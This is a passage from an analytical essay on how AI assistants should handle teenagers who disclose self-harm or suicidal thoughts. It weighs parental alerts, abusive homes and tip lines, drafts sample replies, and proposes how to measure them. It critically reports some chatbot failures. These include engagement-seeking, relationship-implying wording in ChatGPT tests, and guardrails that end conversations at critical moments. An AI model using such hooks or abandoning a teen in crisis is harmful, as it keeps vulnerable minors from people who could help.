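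Parents tended to see high risk after a single worrying sign, such as a mention of suicide or a flirtatious remark, while the experts looked for a pattern, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence on the character. Parents wanted to be notified about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, with summaries of risky conversations and advice on how to bring them up. Experts preferred to involve an adult only in a crisis, and wanted stronger links to professional help.

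Meta's topic lists are close to what these parents asked for, while OpenAI's narrower alerts are closer to the experts' view. The dispute over the ChatGPT tests partly reflects the same disagreement. Common Sense Media expected one explicit message to be enough to trigger an alert, as a parent would, and criticised a system that seemed to wait for a pattern.

But the experts' approach doesn't justify that wait. A girl who writes that she needs a plan to end her life is in crisis by almost any definition. Looking for patterns is more useful with vague remarks. A company could send every explicit statement of intent to a reviewer immediately, and send a remark such as "what's the point of anything" only when similar remarks keep appearing.

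The study is a limited guide to what parents in general want. Yu and colleagues recruited eight parents through an online panel and showed them conversations with invented characters, not with a general assistant. They counted parents who were also experts as experts, and four of the experts completed only part of the study. No teenager gave an opinion on the alerts, but the researchers cite a study in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave the lowest possible rating. Children who like such an app probably don't often review it, but the figure suggests that some teenagers would dislike the broader oversight that the parents wanted.

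### When alerts leave fewer adults informed

The confidentiality studies found that teenagers are less willing to disclose when they expect their parents to find out. Fewer adults could therefore be informed with an alert system than without one. A second illustrative calculation shows when that would happen.

The following quantities describe teenagers in danger who would confide in an assistant if it had no alerts. Let q0 be the share who would tell an adult without the assistant, and q1 the share who would tell one after reading its reply. Among those who still tell no adult, let a be the share whose parents get an alert. Let d be the share of the whole group whom the alerts deter from confiding in the assistant.

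Without alerts, an adult learns about a share q1 of these teenagers. With alerts, an adult learns about q1 + (1 − q1)a of those who still confide, but only q0 of those who don't. Alerts therefore reduce the number of adults who know if

d > (1 − q1)a / (q1 + (1 − q1)a − q0)

In the survey by Pisani and colleagues, 23% of suicidal students had told an adult, so q0 can be 0.23. Nobody has measured q1. Setting it at 0.35 assumes that a good reply persuades another 12 teenagers in every 100 to tell an adult.

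Without alerts, an adult would know about 350 of every 1,000 such teenagers. If alerts reached the parents of half the rest (a = 0.5) and deterred nobody from confiding, an adult would know about 675. Each teenager who stopped confiding would lower that total a little, and deterring 73% of the 1,000 would eliminate the gain. If alerts reached the parents of only 2% of the rest (a = 0.02), the gain would be 13 teenagers, and deterring 10% of the 1,000 would eliminate it.

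The result also depends on how well the assistant persuades teenagers to tell someone:

| Share who tell an adult after the assistant's reply (q1) | Break-even deterrence if a = 0.5 | Break-even deterrence if a = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (the reply makes no difference) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.35 | 73% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 48% | 4% |

If the assistant's reply achieves nothing, a teenager who stops confiding in it loses nothing in this calculation, so alerts can't do harm. The better the assistant is at getting teenagers to talk to someone, the more they lose if alerts drive them away. Palmer and colleagues found that 19.3% of English secondary pupils would hold back in a survey if their parents could see the answers. If alerts deterred the same share, then with q1 at 0.35 they would do good at a = 0.5 and harm at a = 0.02.

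#### Why so few parents might get an alert

The value of a can be low because few families have linked their accounts or because the system misses many teenagers in danger, and the two problems call for different remedies. Teenagers whose accounts aren't linked can't trigger an alert, and alerts wouldn't deter them if they knew this. Among linked teenagers, with q1 still at 0.35, a system that caught 80% of those in danger would have to deter 81% before it did harm. But unlinked teenagers may hear that "ChatGPT tells your parents" and believe it applies to them, just as the girls in Wisconsin expected to avoid services that the notice rule did not cover. An assistant could prevent some of this misunderstanding by telling the teenager whether the account is linked and what would lead to an alert.

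The other possibility is that many families have linked their accounts but the alerts rarely arrive. This is the worst combination, because teenagers who know about the alerts stay quiet and their parents still get little warning. If ChatGPT's alerts are as unreliable as Common Sense Media's tests suggest, linked families could be in this position now.

#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts every informed adult as equally useful, but a mother whose daughter chose to tell her may be in a better position to help than one who received an email about a concern. The calculation also leaves out how quickly the adult finds out, so ten minutes counts the same as three days.

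The formula also assumes that the teenagers who stop confiding are like the rest. They may be the ones with the most to fear at home, who were least likely to tell an adult anyway, and the assistant may have been their only source of help. A deterred teenager might also switch to a companion bot with worse replies, or turn to a friend who fetches a teacher. Some teenagers who know an alert is coming might decide to tell their parents first, which would make alerts more useful than the formula suggests. An alert can also prevent a death by leading parents to search for pills or make a doctor's appointment, and the formula gives that no extra weight.

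These omissions are too large for a company to use the formula to decide whether to have alerts. The formula is more useful for deciding what to measure. A company could estimate *a* from its own records and learn something about *d* by comparing how often teenagers mention suicide before and after their accounts are linked.

### When the parent is the danger

The calculation also leaves out teenagers whose parents are a danger to them. Amara, one of the testers' four characters, lives with an abusive father, and her mother is dead. During the test, the character wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." Common Sense Media counted the missing alert as a failure of the system. But for a real teenager in Amara's situation whose father was the linked parent, an alert might have been more dangerous than no alert.

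She did need an adult, because she was also asking for help with a plan to kill herself, but that adult didn't have to be her father. OpenAI's identity checks can reduce the chance that an alert goes to a stranger, but they can't establish that a correctly identified parent is safe.

OpenAI's current rules give a teenager with an abusive parent few options. She can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so OpenAI has no second adult to contact if the first is the problem. She can refuse the link or end it, but a violent father would be notified that she had ended it and might demand an explanation. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets a user name one person for the company to notify about a serious suicide concern. It is open only to adults, although a fourteen-year-old with an abusive parent needs that choice at least as much.

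A better system would ask teenagers to name another adult, such as an aunt, a grandparent or a coach, when they set up the account rather than during a crisis. That adult would have to accept, and the company would have to check their identity, because an abuser outside the family might try to become the contact. A parent who poses no danger may also resent learning that an aunt was told first. These problems seem less serious than those caused by sending every alert to the same contact regardless of what the teenager has said about home.

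The human reviewer is the best safeguard in the meantime. Before alerting a parent, a reviewer could check the conversation for signs that the parent is violent, or that the teenager expects to be thrown out if the parent learns something else, such as who she is dating. If there are, the reviewer needs someone other than the parent to contact. The researchers who advise on self-injury studies would call a therapist, a family doctor or a local clinic. An AI company won't usually know any of these, so it might have to contact a child protection service, or the emergency services if the teenager's life is in immediate danger.

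Teenagers don't always spell out abuse, and some will falsely claim it to stop an alert. A reviewer who reads "my dad will kill me" has to decide whether it is a figure of speech. If there's time, the assistant could ask what the teenager thinks would happen if a parent knew, which would help both the assistant and the reviewer. If the answer is vague and the danger isn't immediate, it makes sense to contact another adult first, because a message to a parent can't be taken back.

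### Teenagers with no linked parent

Most teenagers may not have an account linked to a parent's, in which case no parent would get an alert. OpenAI has not published how many teenage users have linked accounts, a question Torney and Radesky listed as unanswered when ChatGPT for Teens launched. They also pointed out that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them.

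Older figures from Snapchat suggest how low the share could be. According to The Hill, the company's chief executive said that about 400,000 teenagers' accounts were linked to a parent, out of 60 million daily users under 18, which is less than 1%. ChatGPT's share may be much higher, since OpenAI has promoted the controls heavily to parents after a well-known death. Meta also says the number of American teenagers under supervision on its apps more than doubled in a year, though it didn't give the starting number.

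If 1% of the teenagers in the false-alarm example had linked accounts, and they were typical of the rest, the software would flag about 16 linked teenagers who were in danger. Another 1,984 would be in danger without any alert to a parent, mostly because their accounts weren't linked, which better software wouldn't change. Linked families probably aren't typical, because parents who set up the controls are likely to be attentive already, and teenagers who accept the link may have less to hide.

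Common Sense Media has proposed that OpenAI either extend alerts to teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's or require a link before a teenager can use ChatGPT. Requiring a link would let alerts reach more parents. It would also shut out teenagers whose parents are absent, unsafe or uninterested, and give others a reason to register as adults, which Common Sense Media's testers found easy to do undetected. California's chatbot law doesn't require companies to offer parental alerts.

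Unlinked teenagers therefore have to rely mostly on routes they choose to use themselves. A hotline needs no link and no parent, so it works as well for Amara as for anyone else. But giving her the number helps only if she uses it. A button that opens a text conversation with a counsellor would let her ask for help without speaking aloud in a house where someone might be listening.

### Schools and anonymous tip lines

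Schools have used automated alerts for longer than AI companies have. Many American districts pay for software, from companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian, that scans what students write on school accounts or devices. If it finds signs of suicide or violence, someone at the company or the school reads the message and decides what to do. The adult who responds is often a counsellor who can see the student the same day and find out about the student's home life before calling the family.

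The evidence that this monitoring prevents harm is weak. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), by Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, relies largely on interviews with people who had experience of such software. School staff said it had identified students they would not otherwise have known were at risk. These accounts are good evidence that the software sometimes finds a student in trouble, but they can't establish how often it is wrong, how many students it misses, or whether students who know about it write their worst thoughts somewhere else.

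School monitoring has the same problem at night as the other routes. If a student writes about suicide on a school laptop at 1 a.m., the counsellor is asleep, and the school must either wait or ask the police to visit the home. An AI company that alerted schools would have the same problem, and it would first need to know which school the teenager attends. Alerting schools is more realistic when the school supplies the assistant, as in the North Carolina case against Google, because the school then knows who the student is and can agree with the company beforehand on who answers alerts after hours.

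Tip lines rely on friends, instead of software, to raise a concern. A student anonymously reports a worry about someone by phone, app or website, and staff pass it to the school or, if it's urgent, to the police. Colorado's Safe2Tell, created in response to the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, is one of the oldest, and suicide threats have regularly been among its most common reports. This is encouraging because friends are often the first to hear of such threats and seldom tell an adult. Anonymity removes one of their main reasons for hesitating, the fear that the friend will find out who told. But the number of reports can't show what would have happened without them, and reports can also be malicious or mistaken.

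An assistant could make more use of tip lines than of schools' own software. Some teenagers write to it because they are frightened for someone else, like the persona whose friend had said goodbye and stopped answering. In an emergency, the teenager should call emergency services. If a friend has seemed hopeless for weeks and has demanded secrecy, the assistant could explain that the school or state may have a tip line, help the teenager find it, and suggest reporting the friend's name, what the friend said and when, and whether the friend's home is safe.

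## A reply built from the evidence

A company has to decide what its assistant is for before it can decide how the assistant should answer a teenager who has hurt herself. Some experts think it should not offer minors emotional support at all. Others want it to connect teenagers to people, and many teenagers use it as a private place to talk.

### What the assistant is for

Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab take the strictest view, recommending that teenagers not use chatbots for mental health advice or emotional support. Their best argument is that teenagers may misplace their trust. A girl who has had months of correct algebra help from an assistant will tend to believe its explanation of why she feels numb, although being good at algebra is no evidence that it is right about her. If its tone is kind, she may feel helped and put off telling anyone who could do more.

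Teenagers write to the assistant anyway, and a rule against emotional support doesn't settle how it should answer them. Refusing can also do harm. The systematic review *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* describes work by Collins and colleagues in which safety guardrails hurt users by ending conversations at critical moments. The same review gives the strict view some support, since 21 of its 27 studies reported that chatbots were poor at detecting crises. But even Common Sense Media wants the assistant to respond with a "rapid handoff" to human care, which is close to what the second group wants.

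The Jed Foundation (JED), an American charity that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, argues in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* that the goal should be "connection to care" instead of time spent on the product. JED would keep companion bots away from minors altogether, but it wants other assistants to offer one-tap contact with parents, counsellors and crisis lines, and to help a teenager whose home is unsafe tell a different adult. In its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), the American Psychological Association accepts chatbots as a possible supplement to professional treatment, never a substitute, and opposes any design that draws users away from real-life conversations. OpenAI has also committed to offline support.

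The case for this view is that only a person can look at the wound or take the pills out of the house. But the link may not get the girl help if she trusts no adult or the counsellor has a waiting list. She may also hear every suggestion as a polite way of getting rid of her, as the simulated teenager in *SAFE-Teen* complained.

Teenagers who use an assistant only as a private place to talk have reasons to do so, though none of these organisations argues that it should be only that. Caroline Figueroa, who sat on the panel behind the psychologists' advisory, said on the podcast Health Affairs This Week that chatbots are free, always available and don't judge, while only about half of the teenagers who need mental health care get it. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only private or safe outlet for some young people, such as those with difficult homes.

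But if a chatbot only listens to a girl in danger, nobody who can act on it will know. Her chats are also less private than they may seem, because the company keeps a record of what she types. Common Sense Media found that OpenAI can train its models on teenagers' chats unless the teenager or a parent opts out. And sometimes the chatbot does take the place of a person. Tech Policy Press' *Teens Are Relying on AI for Emotional Support* quotes a boy who had begun asking ChatGPT about his symptoms as saying, "I probably would have asked my mom."

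The German service Krisenchat, which is staffed by people, shows that counselling can be private and still include referral. It is free for people under 25, who can use it by WhatsApp or text message, day and night, without giving their real names. According to *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults*, its volunteer counsellors, who have backgrounds in health or social work, first listen to users and calm them. They refer some users to local services, and they phone an on-call team of doctors and psychologists if someone is acutely suicidal.

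An assistant should probably follow the same order. Many suicidal teenagers have told no adult, and they disclose less when they expect their parents to find out, so more of them will confide in an assistant that listens first. But if the assistant only listens, most of them will still be as alone as they were before.

### The first reply

Suppose a 15-year-old American girl writes late in the evening, "i cut again last night. idk why. dont tell me to talk to my mom". Her account is linked to her mother's under rules like OpenAI's, so her mother can't read the chat but could get an alert if a reviewer thought the girl was in serious danger.

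The reply should start by acknowledging what she wrote. Surveys support this, since teenagers who keep quiet often fear being judged or seen differently. Counsellors' experience supports it too. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* (Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues, 2023) reports that young people in danger at home often bring krisenchat a minor problem first, to test whether they can trust it. No trial has isolated the effect of a kind opening line. A sentence such as "That's a hard thing to write down, and you did it" gives her credit without claiming that the software feels glad.

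The assistant then asks whether her injury needs treatment and whether she is thinking about suicide. It asks both because a minor injury doesn't rule out suicidal thoughts, and an injury may need treatment even if she has none. The case for asking rests on clinicians' judgement and on surveys in which young people said they would be more likely to tell a professional who asked. Koko, an app where users post about their troubles and support one another, offers a useful model of when to stop asking. When its software flagged a post as a possible crisis, it asked about suicidal thoughts, past attempts and current plans, using questions adapted from the American suicide lifeline. As soon as one answer indicated high risk, it stopped asking and displayed crisis services.

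The girl also needs to know who might find out. The best evidence here is a randomised experiment by Ford and colleagues, in which students were no less willing to return to a doctor who explained the limits of confidentiality than to one who didn't mention confidentiality. That result may not carry over to software, and the surveys of parental notice suggest that some teenagers will stop typing when they read about alerts. But false reassurance would be worse, because she would find out when her mother came in after seeing the alert. The company therefore has to give the model accurate information about whether the account is linked.

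#### Asking why not her mother

It would be better to find out what she is afraid of than to suggest her mother anyway or drop the subject, as most replies would. Researchers have come closer to testing this step in trials than any other. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied people whose posts Koko had flagged in the late summer of 2017. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services, and a random half were also asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?"

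Only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of five common reasons for not using such services, and each reason led to a reply of two or three sentences. For instance, someone who feared that a call would bring the police read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. Hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Reported use was 23% higher in the group that got the extra questions.

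This result is encouraging but tentative, because only 41.3% of the participants answered the later question, participants reported their own use, and one of the researchers was a co-founder of Koko. The app didn't record ages, although the average age of users in a separate survey was about 18.

A Dutch trial did not find the same effect. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited people aged 16 and over who had just taken an online test for suicidal thoughts. All had severe thoughts and little wish to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance from a list. One group then read advice written for that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the other read general advice. In the first group, 33.1% clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7%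 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The tailored advice did make people say they were more likely to get in touch later.

The two trials may not conflict. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say what was stopping them, so it tested only the tailored answer. On Koko, the comparison group never got the question, so being asked may be what helps. The Dutch results are consistent with this. Normally fewer than 10% of people who take the Dutch test go on to the helpline's contact page, and a far larger share clicked in both groups. But the trial ended with a screen that offered only "exit" and "helpline", and that alone may have raised the figure. The trials also measured different outcomes. The Dutch trial recorded clicks within minutes, while the Koko trial relied on reported use some hours later.

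Both concerned crisis services, so applying their method to a girl's reluctance to tell her mother is an analogy. The question is still worth asking because her answer determines what the assistant should do next. If she doesn't want to upset her mother, another adult could help break the news. If her mother hits her, the assistant needs to respond to the violence. "What do you think would happen if she knew?" is easier to answer than "Why don't you want to tell her?", which can sound like a demand for an excuse.

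#### Naming a hotline

The hotline belongs in the first reply because the girl may never send a second message. This recommendation rests mainly on expert judgement, from the American Psychological Association and Common Sense Media among others. There is less evidence on what happens after a call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews 24 studies, including one by Gould and colleagues of 376 callers to the American lifeline. Of the suicidal and other crisis callers who received a referral, 44% later used mental health care. The study had no comparison group, and these people had already chosen to call.

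The wording should not require her to see her situation as an emergency. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason for avoiding the helpline, chosen by 27%, was that they felt their problems weren't serious enough. Jaroszewski and colleagues deliberately didn't argue with people who believed they were in no danger, because the researchers couldn't know who was mistaken and didn't want to sound dismissive. The assistant can't know either, but it can tell her that the line is open to her anyway.

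Put together, the first reply might read:

> That's a hard thing to write down, and you did it. We can leave your mom aside for now. First I want to ask, is the cut still bleeding, or is it deep or open? And are you thinking about killing yourself? Your mom can't read this chat, but your account is linked to hers, and if the company thinks you're in serious danger, it can send her an alert. What do you think would happen if she knew? If you want to talk to a person tonight, you can call or text 988 at any hour. You don't have to be suicidal to use it.

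The words "for now" matter because her mother could become involved again in an emergency. If the account weren't linked, the assistant would use the third paragraph to tell her that and to tell her about anyone else the company might contact.

Compare a reply that only lists a hotline:

> I'm sorry you're going through this. You're not alone. If you're thinking about hurting yourself, please call or text 988.

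The reply is accurate and would pass a test that only checked for a hotline. But she has already hurt herself, so "if you're thinking about hurting yourself" reads as though nobody took in her message. The assistant doesn't find out whether she is bleeding or suicidal, or tell her who else might be told. If she doesn't want to ring a stranger, the reply offers her no other option.

The short reply does have advantages, since a frightened girl can read it in five seconds and it can't misstate the rules on alerts. The longer one, at about 110 words, also commits the assistant to a conversation it has to handle well, and many models in *SAFE-Teen* handled such conversations badly. A company whose model can't reliably handle them well might do better to give only the hotline and the two safety questions.

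### Once she has answered

Suppose she writes back that the cut has closed, that she doesn't want to die, and that her mother "would cry and then watch me 24/7". Her mother doesn't sound dangerous. The girl is worried about upsetting her mother and losing her own privacy, and neither worry rules out telling a different adult.

Baldofski and colleagues followed up 247 Krisenchat users whose counsellors had recommended that they seek further help. Of those who named the recommended person or service, a third had been pointed to a psychotherapist or psychiatric service, 23.1% to a school psychologist or social worker, and 20.0% to their parents. Four weeks later, 120 of the 247 (48.6%) had made contact. Nearly three quarters of those 120 had had an appointment or a talk, or had one scheduled.

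The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish how many users would have made contact anyway, and only about half of those invited to the follow-up survey completed it. The users had also exchanged at least 20 messages with a trained person. Still, the kind of adult recommended made no detectable difference to whether users followed the advice, so there is no sign that suggesting another adult instead of the mother makes contact less likely. Those who did make contact were more confident in their ability to handle problems, which is a reason to make the first step small.

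One way to make telling an adult easier is to draft the opening words. This suggestion comes from interviews and expert judgement, not trials. The young adults in Liu and Ishfaq's study wanted a chatbot to help them rehearse difficult conversations. Similarly, the American Psychological Association says a patient with social anxiety could reasonably use one to practise social introductions, but must eventually practise with people. The draft should mention the self-harm, because teenagers sometimes ask an adult for help without disclosing the main problem, and a teacher who hears only "I've been really stressed" may offer help with revision.

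The last step is for the assistant to check in later and ask what happened. JED recommends a message 24 to 72 hours afterwards, modelled on "caring contacts", brief supportive messages that JED says have been shown to reduce suicide attempts. An automated reminder from a chatbot only loosely resembles a caring contact, so this evidence, too, applies only by analogy. In the same letter, JED asks companies to switch off personalised notifications that draw young people back to a product. The two requests are compatible if the girl agrees to the reminder and the assistant sends it only once, to ask about the adult and not to invite her to chat. The preview on her locked phone shouldn't mention self-harm, since her mother might see it.

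The second reply could then be:

> OK. If the cut opens again or starts to look infected, a nurse or doctor needs to see it. You don't want to make your mom cry, and you don't want to be watched all the time. Another adult could help you with both, and even with how to tell her later. Who has been easy to talk to before? It could be an aunt, a coach, the school nurse or a friend's parent. You could text them: "Can I talk to you tomorrow? I've been hurting myself and I don't know how to tell my mom." You can change it so it sounds like you. If it's someone at school, you could ask first what they would have to pass on. Do you want one reminder on Thursday, to see if you got to talk to them?

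She may well refuse. Of the krisenchat users who had not made contact, 47.2% gave reasons related to stigma, 41.7% wanted to manage alone, and 41.7% cited their family's negative beliefs about getting help. The assistant shouldn't repeat its suggestion or abandon it. It can ask what would have to change for her to tell someone, or suggest texting with a counsellor before she tells anyone she knows. Dan, the friend who has taken teen Mental Health First Aid, would eventually tell an adult himself. An assistant can't do that on its own, so what happens after a final refusal depends on how dangerous her situation is and on the company's alert system.

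### When the case changes

#### Immediate danger

If the girl answers that she has taken pills, the assistant should replace nearly all of the sample reply with "Call 911 now. Then wake someone in the house, even if it's your mom. Are you able to call?" Getting help immediately matters more than her reasons for avoiding her mother, unless her mother is the one putting her in danger. If she has a plan but hasn't acted on it, the assistant should put the hotline first, then ask her to move away from whatever she might use and get to another person.

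These changes rest on expert judgement, because no ethical trial could withhold urgent advice from half its participants. The American Psychological Association warns that relying on an app alone in an emergency can be dangerous. The assistant should therefore keep answering until someone is with her, but every message should aim to get someone to her.

#### An unsafe home

If she answers "she'd hit me", the assistant should ask whether she is safe in the house tonight and stop suggesting that her mother be told later. The other adult should live somewhere else. Krisenchat's counsellors usually recommend a professional such as a school psychologist if the authorities may eventually need to be involved, and the youth welfare service if there are clear signs that a child is in danger.

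The girl should know beforehand that a school counsellor may have to report what she tells them. Otherwise she could feel tricked, as Jordan did when the clinician explained confidentiality too late. Asking for a talk is also safer than leaving a text about her mother on a phone her mother might check. Krisenchat tried to exclude users in danger at home from its follow-up survey, so the finding that nearly half made contact doesn't apply to them.

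#### "I was joking, forget it"

On Koko, 281 of the 1,580 people whose posts the software had flagged replied that they were not in a crisis. Given the software's known error rate, the researchers expected only about 150 false alarms. Of the people who denied being in a crisis and answered a later question, 40.7% reported that they had since used a crisis service. Some may have done so only out of curiosity, but many of the denials were probably untrue.

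The assistant still shouldn't call her a liar. It could answer, "OK, you don't have to explain. If any of it was true, you can still contact 988 or tell one adult. Are you safe tonight?" If she says yes, it can return to the homework. It should be accurate about what a deletion removes and what the company keeps. Common Sense Media argues that companies should treat a request to forget a crisis as relevant to safety. That seems right, since a girl who told the truth and then got scared would make the same request as a girl who was joking.

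#### A friend in danger

A teenager who writes that a friend has said goodbye and stopped answering needs instructions before sympathy. The reply should ask where the friend is, then tell the teenager to call 911 with that location and, after that, to call the friend's parents or any adult nearby. If the friend demanded secrecy, the assistant should plainly tell the teenager to break that promise. School programs give the same advice, so applying it here takes little extrapolation.

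When a teenager writes about a friend in distress, the assistant should ask how the teenager is too, once someone is on the way to help the friend. Another 264 of the flagged Koko users said they had been writing about someone else. Of those who answered later, 47.8% had used a crisis service. Some were probably seeking advice for a friend, and others may have been writing about themselves.

#### Ordinary sadness

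When a boy writes that his friends went to the cinema without him, the assistant can help with that problem, perhaps by helping him word a message to one of them, and watch for any sign that being left out is part of something worse. He doesn't need a hotline number, and he might take it to mean that something is badly wrong with him.

Brief automated help can be useful on its own. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* cites a trial of 2,452 adolescents in which a single online exercise of 20 to 30 minutes, which encouraged activities that lift mood, outperformed a comparison program. Unlike a chat, the exercise had a fixed design and an end, but the result suggests that an assistant could reasonably propose one small thing to do tomorrow without adding more.

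#### A user whose age is uncertain

Most of the first reply, including the safety questions, the hotline and the question about what the person fears, would suit someone of 15 or 25. The line about alerts and the choice of helper depend on age. "A trusted adult" sounds odd to a man of thirty, but "someone you trust who could be with you" works for teenagers and adults.

If the user mentions a locker or a curfew, the assistant should follow its teen rules for that conversation. Otherwise, it can ask "Are you still at school?" when discussing whom the user could tell. The answer is obviously useful at that point, so the question sounds less like an identity check and a teenager has less reason to lie. This is a judgement, and nobody seems to have tested the wording.

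### Wording that keeps a teenager talking to the machine

A reply that makes the girl feel understood gives her a reason to return to the assistant, which is easier than texting her aunt. JED cites Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, in which about a third of teenagers who used AI companions had chosen to discuss something important with one instead of a person. The American Psychological Association blames several features that a supportive reply can easily share, including flattery, agreement with whatever the user believes, and a personality that seems to care. It recommends reminders to take breaks, fewer human-like traits and less memory of past conversations.

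Some warm phrases imply a relationship. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT told a teenage persona "I like that we can jump from random questions to science" and invited them to drop by with more. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* objects most strongly to bots that imply they will be hurt or disappointed if the conversation ends. A less manipulative sentence can have a similar effect if it presents the chat as the place to get help.

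| Wording that keeps her in the chat | Wording that leads out of it |
|---|---|
| "I'm always here for you." | "If the talk with your aunt goes badly, we can plan another try." |
| "You can tell me anything." | "Does anyone else know about this?" |
| "Do you want to tell me more about last night?" | "Are you safe right now?" |
| "That sounds so painful. What else happened?" | "You've told me about this fight three times. What would help tomorrow?" |

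Making the assistant cold would not solve this problem. JED wants the assistant to describe itself as "just a machine" and then ask, "Who are the people in your life you can talk to?" The question is good, but a girl who has just confided something shameful could take the description as a rebuff. The experts and parents whom Yu and colleagues interviewed favoured some emotional distance and "soft stops" instead of abrupt refusals. For the girl in the example, a soft stop might mean finishing the draft text to her aunt, asking whether she can sleep, and ending without offering anything more.

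The recommendation to limit memory conflicts with the reminder on Thursday, since an assistant that can't recall Monday's conversation can't ask whether she spoke to her aunt. A company could store the plan (which adult she will talk to, and on which day) and leave out the intimate details that make the assistant seem like an old friend. It should also store whatever it needs for her safety.

No one has tested this wording in a trial with teenagers. The psychologists based their advice on research on attachment and persuasive design, and the wording in the table is a judgement about how to apply it. A company could test the pairs fairly easily by varying the last line of a reply and counting how many teenagers later told someone.

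### How to tell whether the reply works

The main measure should be whether an adult was told. Krisenchat's survey is a good model because it covered both whether users had contacted the recommended person and whether a conversation had taken place. The company could ask the girl in the example after one week, and again after four weeks, whether any adult knows about her self-harm, how they found out, and whether they did anything. It should count adults she told separately from parents who learned through an alert, because otherwise sending more alerts would make the assistant seem more persuasive.

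Easier measures can mislead. People who received the Dutch advice said they were more likely to contact the helpline and were more satisfied with the test, but they were no more likely to click. JED wants companies to publish how often they block suicide-related prompts, how often users connect to 988 or make a safety plan, and whether the protections work for every group of young people. The number of blocked prompts is a poor measure of whether anyone got help. The number of connections to 988 is a much better one, provided the company counts conversations with a counsellor and not taps on a button.

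A randomised trial of the new reply against the current one, with crisis services in both groups, would have to be large. Suppose 35% tell an adult after the current reply, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. By a standard calculation, it would need answers from about 1,470 teenagers in each group. If only half respond, as in krisenchat's follow-up, it would have to enrol about 2,900 in each, which a company with millions of users could do.

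Missing answers are a serious problem because teenagers who are doing badly may be the least likely to reply. On Koko, 50.6% of the people who didn't answer had been classed as high risk, compared with 45.8% of those who did, a difference just short of statistical significance. The company should report how many people in each group didn't respond and check whether its conclusion would still hold if most of those people had told nobody.

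Researchers should also look for harm at follow-up. A girl may tell her aunt, who tells her mother, who takes away her phone. Researchers should ask teenagers whether telling someone made things better or worse, and whether they would do it again. Further self-harm and emergency treatment are the most important outcomes, but measuring them would require a longer study. Results should be reported separately for teenagers with unsafe homes, because an average could hide their experience.

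A French team is testing a related question with human professionals instead of software. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Manon and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that compares professional contact over social media with a list of resources. If contact with a trained human does no better than the list, a company should expect little from an automated conversation. If human contact does much better, the next trial could add an AI assistant as a third group.

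The number of messages is the hardest figure to interpret. If the girl stops writing about self-harm after the second reply, she may be talking to her aunt, or she may have decided that the assistant was no safer than anyone else. The company can learn which only from her answer to the follow-up question.
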